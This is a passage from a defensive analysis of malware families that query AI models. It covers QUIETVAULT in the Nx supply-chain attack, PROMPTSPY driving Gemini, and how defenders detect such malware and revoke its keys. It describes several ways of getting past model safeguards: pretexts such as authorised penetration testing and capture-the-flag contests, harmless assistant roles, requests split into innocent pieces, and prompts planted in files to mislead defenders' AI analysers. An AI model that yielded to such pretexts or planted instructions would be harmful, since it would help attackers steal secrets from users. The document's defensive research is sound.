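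However, PROMPTSTEAL's design tolerates errors better. Windows can run a command directly, so PROMPTSTEAL needs no compiler. If the model's commands omit the network details, the attackers still get the documents, whereas one serious mistake in a C# program stops it from compiling and HONESTCUE has no code to run.

The commands that the model writes for PROMPTSTEAL are not very impressive, since a Windows administrator would know them. Mandiant nevertheless named PROMPTSTEAL, along with PROMPTFLUX, as malware that queries models to evade detection. Querying a model probably helps little with evasion, because the commands still run where security software can monitor them.

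The evidence that attackers used PROMPTSTEAL is much stronger than any published evidence that they used HONESTCUE. CERT-UA and GTIG both reported attacks on Ukraine and linked them to APT28. SSSCIP reported that CERT-UA had only "moderate confidence" in this link, while GTIG stated it without qualification.

Neither organisation has said how many computers PROMPTSTEAL infected, whether it stole any documents, or how often Qwen returned usable commands. GTIG found later samples with added obfuscation and a different method of contacting the control server. The developers evidently thought the program was worth developing further, though neither change concerned the model.

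### QUIETVAULT and the attack on Nx

QUIETVAULT looks for AI tools that the victim has already installed and prompts them, instead of bringing its own API key. These tools are command-line assistants, which let software developers type requests to a model in a text window and can read files and run commands on the developer's machine.

The rest of QUIETVAULT is a fairly conventional credential stealer written in JavaScript. It searches for GitHub and npm tokens, strings that give a program access to an account on those services. GitHub stores code, and npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The malware then uploads the tokens to a new public repository (a project folder) in the victim's own GitHub account, so the attackers didn't have to run a server, but anyone could read the stolen tokens.

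Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* identifies QUIETVAULT as the code that an unknown group injected into Nx, a popular build tool distributed through npm, in August 2025. Google also published part of the prompt that QUIETVAULT used on one victim's computer. It matches a prompt that Wiz had found in the malicious Nx packages, so the two companies were almost certainly looking at the same malware.

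Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes how the attacker exploited a flaw in one of Nx's automated GitHub workflows, stole the token for publishing Nx packages, and released more than a dozen malicious versions. Developers who installed one of these also ran QUIETVAULT. Security companies call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they already trust. The name "s1ngularity" comes from the repositories the malware created.

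Google dates the compromise to 24 August, and Wiz dates the malicious packages to 26 August. The two dates may refer to different steps, since the attacker had to steal the publishing token before releasing the packages.

The damage came in three phases. The first exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users in public repositories. In the second, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. These came from at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. In the third, the attacker used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories from a single organisation. SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* gives totals of more than 2,000 accounts and 7,200 repositories. The account total may count some victims twice, because the second phase relied on tokens stolen in the first.

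### How often QUIETVAULT's AI step worked

The AI step contributed very little to this damage. Wiz collected data on more than a thousand first-phase victims, which makes QUIETVAULT the only one of these families with a published success rate.

QUIETVAULT checked for three assistants, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. It started whichever it found, using the options that turn off permission prompts, and asked it to write a list of interesting files. Conventional code in the malware would then upload those files.

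About half the victims had at least one of the assistants. Most of those had Claude, while roughly 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Q. An installed assistant didn't always run, because some users had no credit left or had never finished setting it up, and Claude sometimes stopped to ask for approval of the option meant to turn off its permission prompts.

The models also refused some requests. Claude rejected almost a quarter of them, Q (which runs on Claude models) behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. The attacker changed the prompt twice during the attack. The first version listed the names of cryptocurrency wallets and key files. The second told the model it was an authorised penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission. That seems to have backfired, because Wiz found the phrase "penetration testing" reflected in the refusals. The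 third version dropped that claim and asked for configuration files.

Almost a quarter of the Gemini requests failed because, by default, the tool could look only inside the current project's folder. Other searches, with all three assistants, covered only the folder containing Nx and uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files every time.

The AI step stole data in fewer than a quarter of cases. This figure appears to include victims who had no AI assistant, because Wiz found uploaded files in 250 cases out of its sample of more than a thousand. Among the victims who had one, the rate would then be somewhat under half. But a case could count as a success even if the only files uploaded were Nx's own. From the more than 20,000 files that the AI step uploaded in the sample, Wiz extracted fewer than 100 different working secrets, and it saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency. The attack as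 a whole exposed more than 2,000 verified secrets, so most of them must have come from QUIETVAULT's conventional code.

Mandiant described a larger role for the AI in its annual report, writing that in one case QUIETVAULT's prompts "helped locate and steal GitHub and NPM tokens". This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Wiz found that the malware extracted those tokens directly, and GTIG wrote that it used AI to look for other secrets. Mandiant probably combined the two steps when summarizing.

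An attack on one of Mandiant's clients shows how much harm a single stolen token can do. According to Google Cloud, an employee opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, the plugin updated itself, and QUIETVAULT stole the employee's GitHub token. Within three days, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 had moved from GitHub into the client's Amazon cloud account and given itself full administrator rights. It copied files, shut down production servers and made the client's internal repositories public. QUIETVAULT also tried to search the employee's computer with an AI assistant, but Google's account of the break-in doesn't depend on anything the search found.

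Malicious code had tried this approach before QUIETVAULT. In July 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into Amazon's Q extension for a code editor, telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Wiz found that the attacker had written the command incorrectly, and Amazon said it had not run successfully on customers' systems.

Malware that uses the victim's own AI assistant avoids one of HONESTCUE's problems, because it has no attacker's key that a provider could revoke. But it depends on which assistant the victim has installed and how they have configured it.

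### PROMPTLOCK and FRUITSHELL

PROMPTLOCK is ransomware that has an AI model write short programs in Lua, a simple scripting language, and executes them while it runs. The scripts search the disk, copy files off the machine and encrypt them, on Windows and Linux. The Slovak security company ESET discovered it in August 2025 and called it the first known AI-driven ransomware.

It later turned out to be part of an academic project, as Wiz noted, and GTIG listed it as an experimental proof of concept.

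PROMPTLOCK's design goes further than HONESTCUE's in two ways. It uses its model to examine the files it finds and make decisions based on them, including what to write in a ransom note tailored to the victim. The model also runs locally, so no outside provider can log the requests or cut off access. Wiz pointed out that attackers with a local model could also retrain it to refuse fewer requests. However, a capable model is large and needs a fairly powerful computer, which is a serious drawback for malware meant to go unnoticed.

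FRUITSHELL appears in the same GTIG table but doesn't query a model. It is a publicly available reverse shell, a program on the victim's computer that connects to the attacker and lets them run commands there. Its code contains fixed prompts aimed at the defenders' AI. If a security product passes the file to a language model for analysis, the model may follow the prompts as instructions and overlook the malware. GTIG has seen FRUITSHELL in real attacks but did not report whether the prompts worked.

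### PROMPTSPY, which lets Gemini operate the phone

PROMPTSPY runs on Android phones and also uses an AI model. ESET found it in February 2026, after someone in Argentina uploaded four samples to VirusTotal. An earlier version without the AI feature had been uploaded there from Hong Kong in January.

PROMPTSPY's main purpose is to give a human operator remote control of an Android phone. The operator can watch the screen, tap and type as if holding the device, and record the PIN or pattern that unlocks it. This control lasts only while the malware is running, and Android users often close apps by swiping them away in the list of recent apps. Many phones let the user lock an app in that list so that it stays open, and PROMPTSPY tries to lock itself this way.

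The difficulty is that the steps for locking an app differ between manufacturers and versions of Android. Malware authors usually write down fixed screen positions or button names, which fail on a phone with a different layout. PROMPTSPY asks Gemini instead, in a loop:

1. It opens the list of recent apps and uses Android's accessibility service, which exists to help disabled people use their phones, to read what is on the screen. The result is a text description of every element, including its label and position.
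2. It sends this description to Gemini along with a goal, which is to lock the app.
3. Gemini replies in a fixed format with an action, such as a long press, and the coordinates where the malware should perform it.
4. The malware carries out the action, reads the new screen and sends that to Gemini as well.

The loop continues until Gemini reports that the app is locked. PROMPTSPY saves the earlier prompts and replies as context for Gemini. It also instructs Gemini to report success only when the screen shows that the task is finished. The victim sees a loading screen throughout.

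GTIG identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found that the prompt gives it a harmless role, apparently to get past its safety filters. In ESET's copy of the prompt, that role is "an Android automation assistant". On its own, a request to tap the right part of a screen looks much like one from a legitimate automation tool.

ESET and GTIG disagree somewhat about how far the AI could go. ESET described it as a relatively minor part of the malware, with a model and prompt that the operators cannot change. GTIG noticed that the code supplies the goal separately from the main prompt and concluded that the developer probably wanted to use the same loop for other tasks. Both could be right, since a developer can build a general tool and use it for only one thing. Locking the app is the only goal that either company has published.

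GTIG also presented PROMPTSPY as a shift towards "autonomous attack orchestration", which seems too strong for what the analysts found. Gemini chooses actions without human help, but only to keep the app open, and a person with a remote connection mostly controls the spying that follows. The malware's other defences don't need a model. For example, when the victim tries to uninstall it, the malware covers the button with an invisible rectangle that blocks the tap.

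It is unclear whether PROMPTSPY has reached any victims. ESET had not seen it in its telemetry and thought it might be a proof of concept. But ESET also found a website that had distributed the samples and a fake bank page in Spanish that copied Chase's branding. Both sites were offline by the time ESET examined them. The app's name, MorganArg, probably stands for "Morgan Argentina". Someone had prepared a fraud apparently aimed at Argentina, while GTIG has not reported any such preparation for HONESTCUE. Google said in May that it had disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY and that its app store contained no apps with the malware.

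### How much each program leaves to the model

The table leaves out FRUITSHELL, which makes no request to a model.

| Malware | What it asks for | Which model, and how it reaches it | What happens to the answer | Use against victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONESTCUE | C# code for a downloader | Gemini, version not published, through the API | The malware compiles and runs it | None reported |
| PROMPTFLUX | New VBScript code for itself | Gemini 1.5 Flash, through the API with a hard-coded key | One version only logs it; GTIG reported no completed rewrite | None reported; unable to compromise a device when GTIG examined it |
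| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | One-line Windows commands | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face, probably with stolen tokens | The malware runs the commands unchecked | Yes, by APT28 in Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | A list of files that may contain secrets | Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, through tools on the victim's machine | The malware uploads the listed files to GitHub | Yes, more than 1,700 users in the first phase of the Nx attack |
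| PROMPTLOCK | Lua scripts and decisions about files | A local model | The malware runs the scripts | None reported; an academic project |
| PROMPTSPY | The next tap or swipe | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, through the API with replaceable keys | The malware performs the action and sends back the new screen | Unclear; signs of a campaign in Argentina |

HONESTCUE uses a model to write a fixed function, PROMPTFLUX to rewrite the malware, PROMPTSTEAL to write commands, and PROMPTSPY to choose actions. HONESTCUE and PROMPTFLUX both call Gemini to avoid detection, but HONESTCUE is closer to PROMPTSTEAL in what it leaves to the model. In both HONESTCUE and PROMPTSTEAL, the author decided in advance what the model's code should do, and anyone who finds the prompt can see what that is.

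PROMPTSPY's prompt reveals less about what the malware will do, because it contains the rules and the goal, but the taps depend on a screen that the author has never seen. Wiz objected to the earlier cases that the attackers could have generated the code in advance. That objection is much weaker here because PROMPTSPY's author would have to work out the right taps for every phone.

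## Why would Gemini answer such a prompt, and what can Google do about it?

Gemini has little reason to refuse HONESTCUE's prompt, which looks like an ordinary programming request. Installers and updaters also download and run files, so someone writing one in C# could send Gemini almost the same words. HONESTCUE is malicious because an attacker controls the file it downloads and the computer's owner hasn't agreed to run it, but neither fact appears in the prompt. Google Threat Intelligence Group expects attackers to get past models' safety measures this way, by requesting innocent-looking code and fitting it into a larger malicious program.

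GTIG's judgement that the prompt would seem harmless out of context is more convincing for some of the published prompts than for others. The request for code that prints a greeting is plainly harmless, and the temporary-file downloader works much like a simple installer. The in-memory downloader is more suspicious, because it has to run a program straight from the internet without writing any files. Legitimate software sometimes loads plug-ins from memory, but it rarely needs to forbid writing files altogether. Both downloader prompts also call the main block of code "Stage2", a common term in malware, though harmless programs can have stages too. An experienced analyst might well have asked what the code was for.

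### Judging a request by its stated purpose

PROMPTFLUX's prompts are much easier to refuse than HONESTCUE's because they ask outright for code that evades antivirus software. After finding PROMPTFLUX, Google strengthened Gemini and its classifiers, separate programs that sort acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. GTIG wrote that this enables the model to refuse such requests in future.

But attackers can lie about their purpose. In one case GTIG described, a hacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini declined to give details. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which security enthusiasts break into practice systems, and Gemini helped. The hacker later used the same excuse when asking about phishing and other attacks. GTIG pointed out that the questions would have been harmless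 from a real contestant, and said that Google was still working out how to balance usability and security.

HONESTCUE's author didn't need a cover story, since the prompts state no purpose. A model could refuse every request for code that downloads and runs a file, but it would then turn away many programmers to stop a few attackers. Suppose, as an invented example, that Gemini receives a million such requests and 100 of them come from malware. A filter that caught 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would stop 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. A real filter would probably do worse, because a legitimate request may have exactly the same wording as a malicious one.

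Gemini could also ask what the program is for. A person could answer in a few seconds, but HONESTCUE would try to compile the question and fail. Legitimate software that calls the API for code would fail too. Gemini could instead write the downloader with a check that the file has a trusted digital signature, which is good practice for updaters anyway. An attacker could tell Gemini to leave the check out, but that would make the request look more suspicious.

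### What refusal tests measure

Researchers have tested many models on requests for malicious code, but few of the tests resemble HONESTCUE's prompts. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public sets of test prompts. In most of them, the prompts either state a harmful aim openly or combine it with a jailbreak, a trick or pretext meant to get past a model's refusals.

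Even openly malicious requests often succeeded. In the RMCBench test set, 11 models refused about 40% of malicious requests written in plain language and only 12% of those that asked them to complete or change existing code. In MalwareBench, 29 models refused 61% of plain requests on average and 40% after the researchers added jailbreaks. Young and Moody warn against comparing refusal rates from different test sets, because the prompts and scoring rules differ. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages may not apply to current models.

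Three of the sets include requests that look harmless:

- CIRCLE tests models that can run code as well as write it. It asks them to use up a computer's processor time, memory or disk space, in both an openly malicious version and a plausible one. The models refused the plausible version less often.
- MOCHA splits a malicious program into innocent-looking pieces and requests them over several turns of a conversation. For one model, this lowered the refusal rate by 54 percentage points.
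- Scam2Prompt contains 1,559 ordinary requests from software developers, which never mention anything malicious. Depending on the model, between 13% and 44% of the answers contained malicious code, specifically code with the web addresses of scam sites.

None of these quite matches HONESTCUE. In Scam2Prompt the answer is harmful, so a provider could check it against a list of known scam addresses. HONESTCUE's question and Gemini's answer are both ordinary. MOCHA is closer, but there the model has access to the earlier turns and may detect what the pieces do together. HONESTCUE sends only one piece, and the rest of the program stays on the victim's machine.

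A test built around HONESTCUE's prompts would also be hard to score, because refusing them isn't clearly the right answer. Researchers would have to measure how often a model refuses legitimate programmers, too. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 does something similar with its False Refusal Rate, which is how often a model turns down harmless requests that resemble attacks. MOCHA reports that training on its prompts made models refuse more malicious requests without lowering their scores on two standard coding tests. That is encouraging, but those tests are mostly short programming puzzles, so a model could do just as well on them and still refuse legitimate requests, such as for help writing an updater.

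### What Google can learn from the account

Google can look for patterns across requests as well as examine the text of each one. Copies of HONESTCUE with the same hard-coded prompt send the same words, and if they also share an API key, all their requests arrive under one account. For example, Google might see the same short request for a downloader coming from home computers in a dozen countries.

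A popular phone app might also send a fixed prompt from thousands of places, so this pattern isn't proof of malware. A prompt that matches one in a known malware sample is much better evidence. Google's analysts have HONESTCUE's files, so they can extract the prompts and search for the accounts that sent them. An exact search would miss reworded prompts. A search for similar wording might find them, but it would also find people who tried the prompts out of curiosity after GTIG published them.

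Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) hasn't said whether Google ran such a search for HONESTCUE, but Google looks for patterns across many requests. GTIG says Google's systems recognised the campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning, which used more than 100,000 prompts, while the campaign was still going on. GTIG also noticed that APT45, a North Korean group, was sending thousands of repetitive prompts about software vulnerabilities.

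Refusals can also help Google find attackers. UNC795, a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week, triggered Gemini's safety systems by asking for things that broke Google's rules. Gemini refused, and Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets. A prompt that seems harmless may never trigger those systems, so Google would probably have to find HONESTCUE's account another way, such as through the malware samples.

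Once Google has found the account, it can revoke a single key, disable the project that the key belongs to, or disable the whole account, which may own several projects. Disabling the project or account is harder for an attacker to get around, because someone who loses only a key can create another in the same project. Google disabled all the accounts and AI Studio projects that it had identified as part of Xanthorox, a criminal service that was advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI but ran on Gemini and other companies' products. AI Studio is Google's website for developers who build software with Gemini.

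In May 2026, Google listed its defences against misuse of Gemini as classifiers, protections within the model and disabling malicious accounts. The first two suit PROMPTFLUX, whose prompts reveal their purpose. Using them to block HONESTCUE would also mean refusing legitimate programmers, so disabling accounts is probably the most useful of the three.

Outsiders can check very little of this. GTIG's reports don't give the number of accounts Google disabled, how long they had been active, how many of their owners came back under other names, or the refusal rates before and after Google strengthened its classifiers. A researcher could send the published HONESTCUE prompts to Gemini today, but the result wouldn't show how the version that HONESTCUE called in 2025 responded. A refusal might mean only that Google had blocked those exact words.

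### Why the key is a weakness, and how attackers get around it

An ordinary downloader contacts a server that the attacker chose, possibly in a country where the authorities ignore complaints. HONESTCUE has to contact Google, which can cut it off without anyone's permission. The API key also links separate infections. If copies on 50 computers use the same key, Google's records should show requests with that key from about 50 places. Google may therefore be able to estimate how many machines ran HONESTCUE, even if none of the victims noticed.

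A stolen key is less useful to investigators because it leads to the customer it was stolen from rather than the attacker. The malware's requests are mixed in with that customer's normal traffic, and revoking the key may break the customer's own software. Google would still want to revoke the key, but would have to help the customer recover.

Stolen access to AI models is easy to find. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that sellers sometimes offer it at 70% to 90% off normal subscription prices. Some sellers open accounts under fake identities, and others take over other people's. In a companion article, Okta traces many of the takeovers to infostealers, malware that collects login details from infected computers. Criminals sell this data in bundles that can include session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and API keys.

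Attackers can also take keys from software that stores many of them in one place. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) gave One API and New API as examples, two platforms popular with people in countries that restrict access to AI services. Attackers regularly collect keys from them by exploiting known weaknesses such as unchanged default passwords. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a widely used tool that connects programs to several AI providers. GTIG thought this could expose many keys. Check Point Research (2026) also found attackers collecting large numbers of keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Groq, Mistral and Hugging Face.

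SecurityBrief reported that an attacker entered a company's cloud account with an exposed GitHub token, switched on its AI services and asked for more computing power to run models there, without needing to steal an AI key.

Anthropic (2026) described a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys to sustain a campaign against multiple victims. That hacker could presumably switch to another key when one stopped working. HONESTCUE's author could buy a new key just as easily but, unlike PROMPTSPY's operators, probably couldn't send it to copies of the malware already on victims' machines.

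Some attackers spread their requests over many accounts. GTIG found a Chinese group using a relay, a server that combines several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and passes requests through them. The provider sees the relay's address instead of the user's, and no single account looks unusually busy. GTIG suggested that providers look for network traffic typical of these relays. Searching all accounts for a known prompt should still work, as long as the relay doesn't change the wording.

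### Models that Google doesn't control

Google can't revoke access to another company's model, such as the one PROMPTSTEAL used, but publishing prompts, as GTIG did, lets other providers search their own records for the same prompts.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no provider to contact. Google Threat Intelligence Group has acknowledged that there are "no direct mitigations" to stop attackers from developing their own AI tools. But if the attacker runs the model on a rented server, the malware has to contact that server, which defenders can block like any other. Its traffic is also no longer hidden among normal requests to Google.

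Malware could instead use a model that the victim has already installed. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, showed that this can work without a remote API. But the attacker can't choose the model, and some will refuse. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, readily wrote code to list the files in a folder but refused an openly malicious request to exploit a known security flaw. A hosted model might have responded in much the same way, so running the model locally does not by itself remove its refusals.

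If the victim has no suitable model, the malware would have to bring one. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether very small models could write useful code for an attacker already inside a computer. It compared seven open models, ranging from 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on two tasks in two programming languages. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters failed throughout. Those with 360 and 500 million had limited success, and only the largest was reliable on both tasks.

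In its best configuration, the largest model scored between 99% and 100% on each task, but the score counts a success if at least one of five attempts works. If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^5.$$

With $p = 0.6$, this is already about 99%. A model can therefore get a near-perfect score and still fail fairly often on a single try, and malware that can't test the code might get only one try.

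Hortea and colleagues concluded that models this small are not yet dependable enough to replace handwritten malware code and still need too much computing power for widespread use in malware. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the largest model would take about 3 gigabytes, which is a lot to download unnoticed. The researchers expect the minimum workable size to fall as small models improve. They did not test compressed models or models with extra training for these tasks, so the minimum may already be lower than their results suggest.

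## What can defenders find in the file and on the infected machine?

HONESTCUE's file has to contain the request to Gemini and the code that handles the reply, and compiling the reply leaves traces on the infected machine. Defenders can look for all of these, but legitimate software often contains the same text and leaves the same traces.

Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks HONESTCUE's author probably wanted to undermine static analysis. The design works for the second stage because a scanner that checks the file on arrival has no downloading code to match.

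A hash of one copy of the second stage wouldn't help much in detecting others. Gemini may write the code differently next time, and even identical source code would produce a new hash, because the .NET Framework's compiler puts a timestamp and a random identifier into each program it builds. A signature based on names in the code would last longer, because the published downloader prompts specify the name of the main block and the .NET functions for each step. Those names should appear in nearly every version, but a scanner can match them only if it examines the compiled program during its brief time in the temporary folder or later in memory.

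The original file is easier to detect because it stays the same from run to run. A hash from GTIG's list of indicators will match every copy of one version, but not the next version. The author made many versions, so defenders need signatures for the parts the author is least likely to change.

### What the file still contains

Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* very probably also describes HONESTCUE, though not by that name. It describes an unfinished program that requests C# code from Gemini and compiles it in memory. The program's prompt begins with the same words as the greeting prompt that GTIG published, although Rubrik called the program a remote-access tool and GTIG called HONESTCUE a downloader and launcher.

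Rubrik's analysts found several things that a scanner could search for:

- the address of the Gemini API
- a hard-coded API key
- the text of the prompt
- the name of a component, InMemoryCompiler.dll, that compiles and runs the C# code
- a reference to a .pdb file, which holds debugging information for the developer and which Rubrik took as a sign that the malware was still in development

The hard-coded key fills a gap in GTIG's account, which did not describe where HONESTCUE keeps its key.

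The author could rename the component or reword the prompt in the next version without affecting how the malware works. Signs of the model it calls, its way of logging in to that model and the compiler should last longer, because the design needs all three. An author can still disguise these signs. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, encoded its requests. Rubrik also expects some malware authors to move the AI requests to their own control servers, which would keep the API key out of the file.

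### Searching for keys and prompts

Analysts usually search for such clues with YARA, a language for describing patterns in files. A YARA rule lists strings of text or bytes and sets a condition, such as "the first string and at least one of the others". A scanner then reports every file in a collection that meets the condition. A .NET program such as HONESTCUE normally stores its text with two bytes per character, so a rule that looks only for one-byte text would miss HONESTCUE's prompt.

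*Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, published in September 2025 by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, describes how the team searched for embedded API keys and prompts to find malware that queries AI models.

The researchers searched for API keys and prompts. They wrote YARA rules to find keys based on the formats that different providers use. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain a fixed identifier encoded in base64. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro reported finding more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 different keys in a year of VirusTotal files. The researchers also searched programs for text structured like instructions to a model, then used a small language model to assess whether the instructions looked malicious.

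The key search produced far too many files to examine by hand, and most were ordinary, harmless software in which developers had left keys, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* reports that SentinelLABS narrowed the search to files with several keys because it expected a malware author to want spares. This is a sensible shortcut, but it would miss malware with only one key.

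The search led to MalTerminal, a Windows program that asks OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell. The researchers also found related Python scripts. Çıtak (2025), in *Sentinelone finds malterminal malware using OpenAI GPT-4*, reports that they dated the program from an OpenAI service address in the file. OpenAI shut that service down in late 2023, so someone probably wrote the program before then. That would make it about two years older than HONESTCUE and possibly the earliest known malware of its kind.

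MalTerminal starts by prompting its operator to choose which of the two programs to generate. This suggests that an attacker runs it by hand, perhaps on their own computer, rather than leaving it to work unattended on a victim's. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and said it might be a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security tests.

SentinelLABS showed that searching for keys and prompts can turn up previously unrecognised malware. The search finds only malware whose keys or prompts are readable in the file, and it's unclear how much it misses because nobody knows how many AI-querying programs are on VirusTotal.

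### False alarms

A public YARA rule, LLM_API_Gemini, looks for references to the Gemini API. Its author, "llm-api-abuse-pilot", describes the target as "PROMPTFLUX / HONESTCUE-style". MalwareBazaar, a public database of malware samples, records one sighting for the rule, on 14 July 2026, but lists no matching samples. It also records one sighting for the same author's OpenAI API rule, in the same second. One file may have matched both rules, or the author may have been testing them.

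One sighting is too few to judge how accurate the rule is. But its description suggests that it could also match harmless programs, such as a translation app or a customer-service chatbot, because any program with a Gemini feature has to refer to the Gemini API.

Nicole Fishbein, a researcher at the security company Intezer, ran a YARA rule for AI keys across VirusTotal and extracted 647 different keys from 659 files (*How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, 2026). About 62% of the keys were for Gemini. At least 65% of the files were Android apps, and the share may be as high as 84%. One pirated Italian dictionary contained 37 keys for three AI providers, so a file with many keys isn't necessarily malware.

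A few of the files were malicious, including three copies of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. Fishbein wrote that these "happened to carry API keys" and did not report that they queried a model. So a malicious file may contain an AI key without querying a model.

HONESTCUE runs on Windows, and only about 33 of Fishbein's files (5%) were Windows programs, so limiting the search by file type would remove most of the false alarms. Defenders could narrow it further by requiring the same file to contain references to the Gemini API and the C# compiler, and a phrase from one of the published prompts. Some legitimate coding assistants might meet the first two conditions, but few would also contain a request for a class named "Stage2". The rule would stop working, however, if the malware's author reworded the prompt.

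About 99.5% of the keys in Fishbein's results no longer worked. Some were probably old, but she thinks AI providers also scan VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke the ones they find. HONESTCUE's developer seems to have used VirusTotal to test drafts. If those drafts contained a readable key, uploading them may have exposed it to Google.

A suspicious string can mislead in other ways. Akamai's researchers expected a malicious file that matched several YARA rules to generate code with a model, but the malware apparently only imitated the address of an AI service as camouflage.

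A prompt can also make malware look more capable than it is. Rubrik described malware that steals browser cookies and targets folders such as Desktop and Documents. Its GenerateEvasionTechnique function prompts a model for ways to avoid the defences on the machine, which Rubrik considered a novel technique. Unit 42 analysed malware with a function of the same name and found that it never runs the model's answer as code. Another function, AnalyzeTargetEnvironment, sends details of the computer to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and requests a number between 1,000 and 5,000. The malware then pauses for that many milliseconds, or for two seconds if the model doesn't answer, so the AI contributes almost nothing. Analysts who find a prompt therefore still have to check what the program does with the reply. GTIG's account of HONESTCUE is more convincing on this point because it explains how the malware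 compiles and runs Gemini's code.

### Traces of the compiler

One of the temporary files from compiling Gemini's code has a name ending in ".cmdline" and contains instructions for the C# compiler, csc.exe.

Sigma is a common format for rules about log entries, as YARA is for rules about files. Defenders write a rule once and convert it into the query language of whatever product stores their logs. *Dynamic CSharp Compile Artefact* (frack113, 2022) is a Sigma rule whose only condition is that a program creates a file with a name ending in ".cmdline". The rule relies on that file being written to disk, even though its description mentions programs that can compile C# "without touching disk".

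The rule has the severity level "low", which is appropriate because many harmless activities can trigger it. A guide published with the rule lists four:

- programmers building software with Microsoft's development tools
- scheduled jobs that generate and compile code
- administrators who use PowerShell to compile small pieces of C#
- automated systems that build and test software whenever a programmer changes it

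The guide suggests ignoring events from known tools, including PowerShell. The rule would then produce fewer alerts, but attackers also use PowerShell, and a defender who ignored all its events would miss those attacks.

A better approach is to check which program started the compiler, csc.exe. A development tool might run it hundreds of times a day on a programmer's computer, but it would be much stranger for a program in an accountant's Downloads folder to start it, especially if that program had just contacted Gemini. This wouldn't prove an attack, but it would be unusual enough to investigate.

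HONESTCUE uses a technique that MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists as "Compile After Delivery", in which attackers send source code and compile it on the victim's machine. MITRE explains that they do this because many security products concentrate on finished programs and may pay less attention to text. HONESTCUE is slightly unusual because Gemini delivers the source code and the attacker never has to possess it. The steps on the victim's machine are the same, so rules that defenders wrote for older malware should also work on HONESTCUE.

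Existing detection rules for MITRE's technique use three kinds of log entry. Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool, records new processes as event 1 and new files as event 11. Windows itself can record new processes as event 4688. Many home computers would have none of these records, because users normally have to install Sysmon and turn on Windows' process logging.

Blocking the compiler altogether is harder than watching it. Victor and Fernandez pointed out that preventive controls can't easily stop this technique, because it misuses a feature built into Windows.

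Antivirus products get another chance to detect malicious code when it runs. MITRE recommends the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which Windows uses to pass code to the installed antivirus product once the code is no longer obfuscated. Since version 4.8, the .NET Framework has also used AMSI to submit programs that load directly from memory. This lets the antivirus product scan the final payload of the in-memory version of HONESTCUE's downloader, even though that payload never has to exist as a file. The product may still not recognise the payload as malicious.

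### The Cork experiment

In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) at University College Cork tested whether rewriting malware with AI defeats file signatures and behavioural detection equally. They used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to write a Linux shell script (a text file of commands) that found a folder named "secret", compressed it and sent it to a web server. For safety, the server was on the same computer and the folder contained only test files.

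The researchers then had Cursor write YARA rules that detected the script, and a small program to apply them. They asked for a new script that did the same job but evaded the detector, then for new rules to catch it. They repeated this until they had six variants of the original script.

Every variant got past the rules that existed when Cursor wrote it. Cursor disguised pieces of text and used a different program to send the data each time. The instructions to Cursor were a few sentences in plain English, so an attacker would have needed very little skill.

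To test behavioural detection, the researchers ran all seven scripts under two monitoring tools. The first, strace, records a program's requests to the operating system. It recorded the same three events for every script: the script started a compression program, that program read the secret folder, and a connection to the server followed. The second, Falco, raises an alert when an event matches a rule. The researchers gave it one rule for reading the folder and another for connecting to the server, and all seven scripts triggered both.

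The result supports behavioural detection, but YARA faced a harder test than Falco. Cursor could run the YARA detector and keep changing a script until it passed, whereas nobody asked it to evade Falco. An attacker who could test against the behavioural rules might have hidden the connection or spread the steps over several hours. Roedig and colleagues plan to study malware that reorders or delays its steps.

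The experiment also used weak YARA rules. Cursor wrote each one for a specific script, and the researchers acknowledged that a human analyst would probably have tried to make them more general. The Falco rules had an advantage because they named the exact folder and server, and real defenders rarely know in advance which folder an attacker will choose. The experiment included no legitimate programs, so it didn't measure how often either method would raise a false alarm. A backup program, for example, also reads folders, compresses them and sends them to a server.

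Falco evaluates each event separately, so it couldn't check whether the same program read the folder and then connected to the server. The researchers matched the two alerts themselves, which was easy in a test where the alerts came a fraction of a second apart. On a busy company network, defenders would need other software to match them.

### How far the result applies to HONESTCUE

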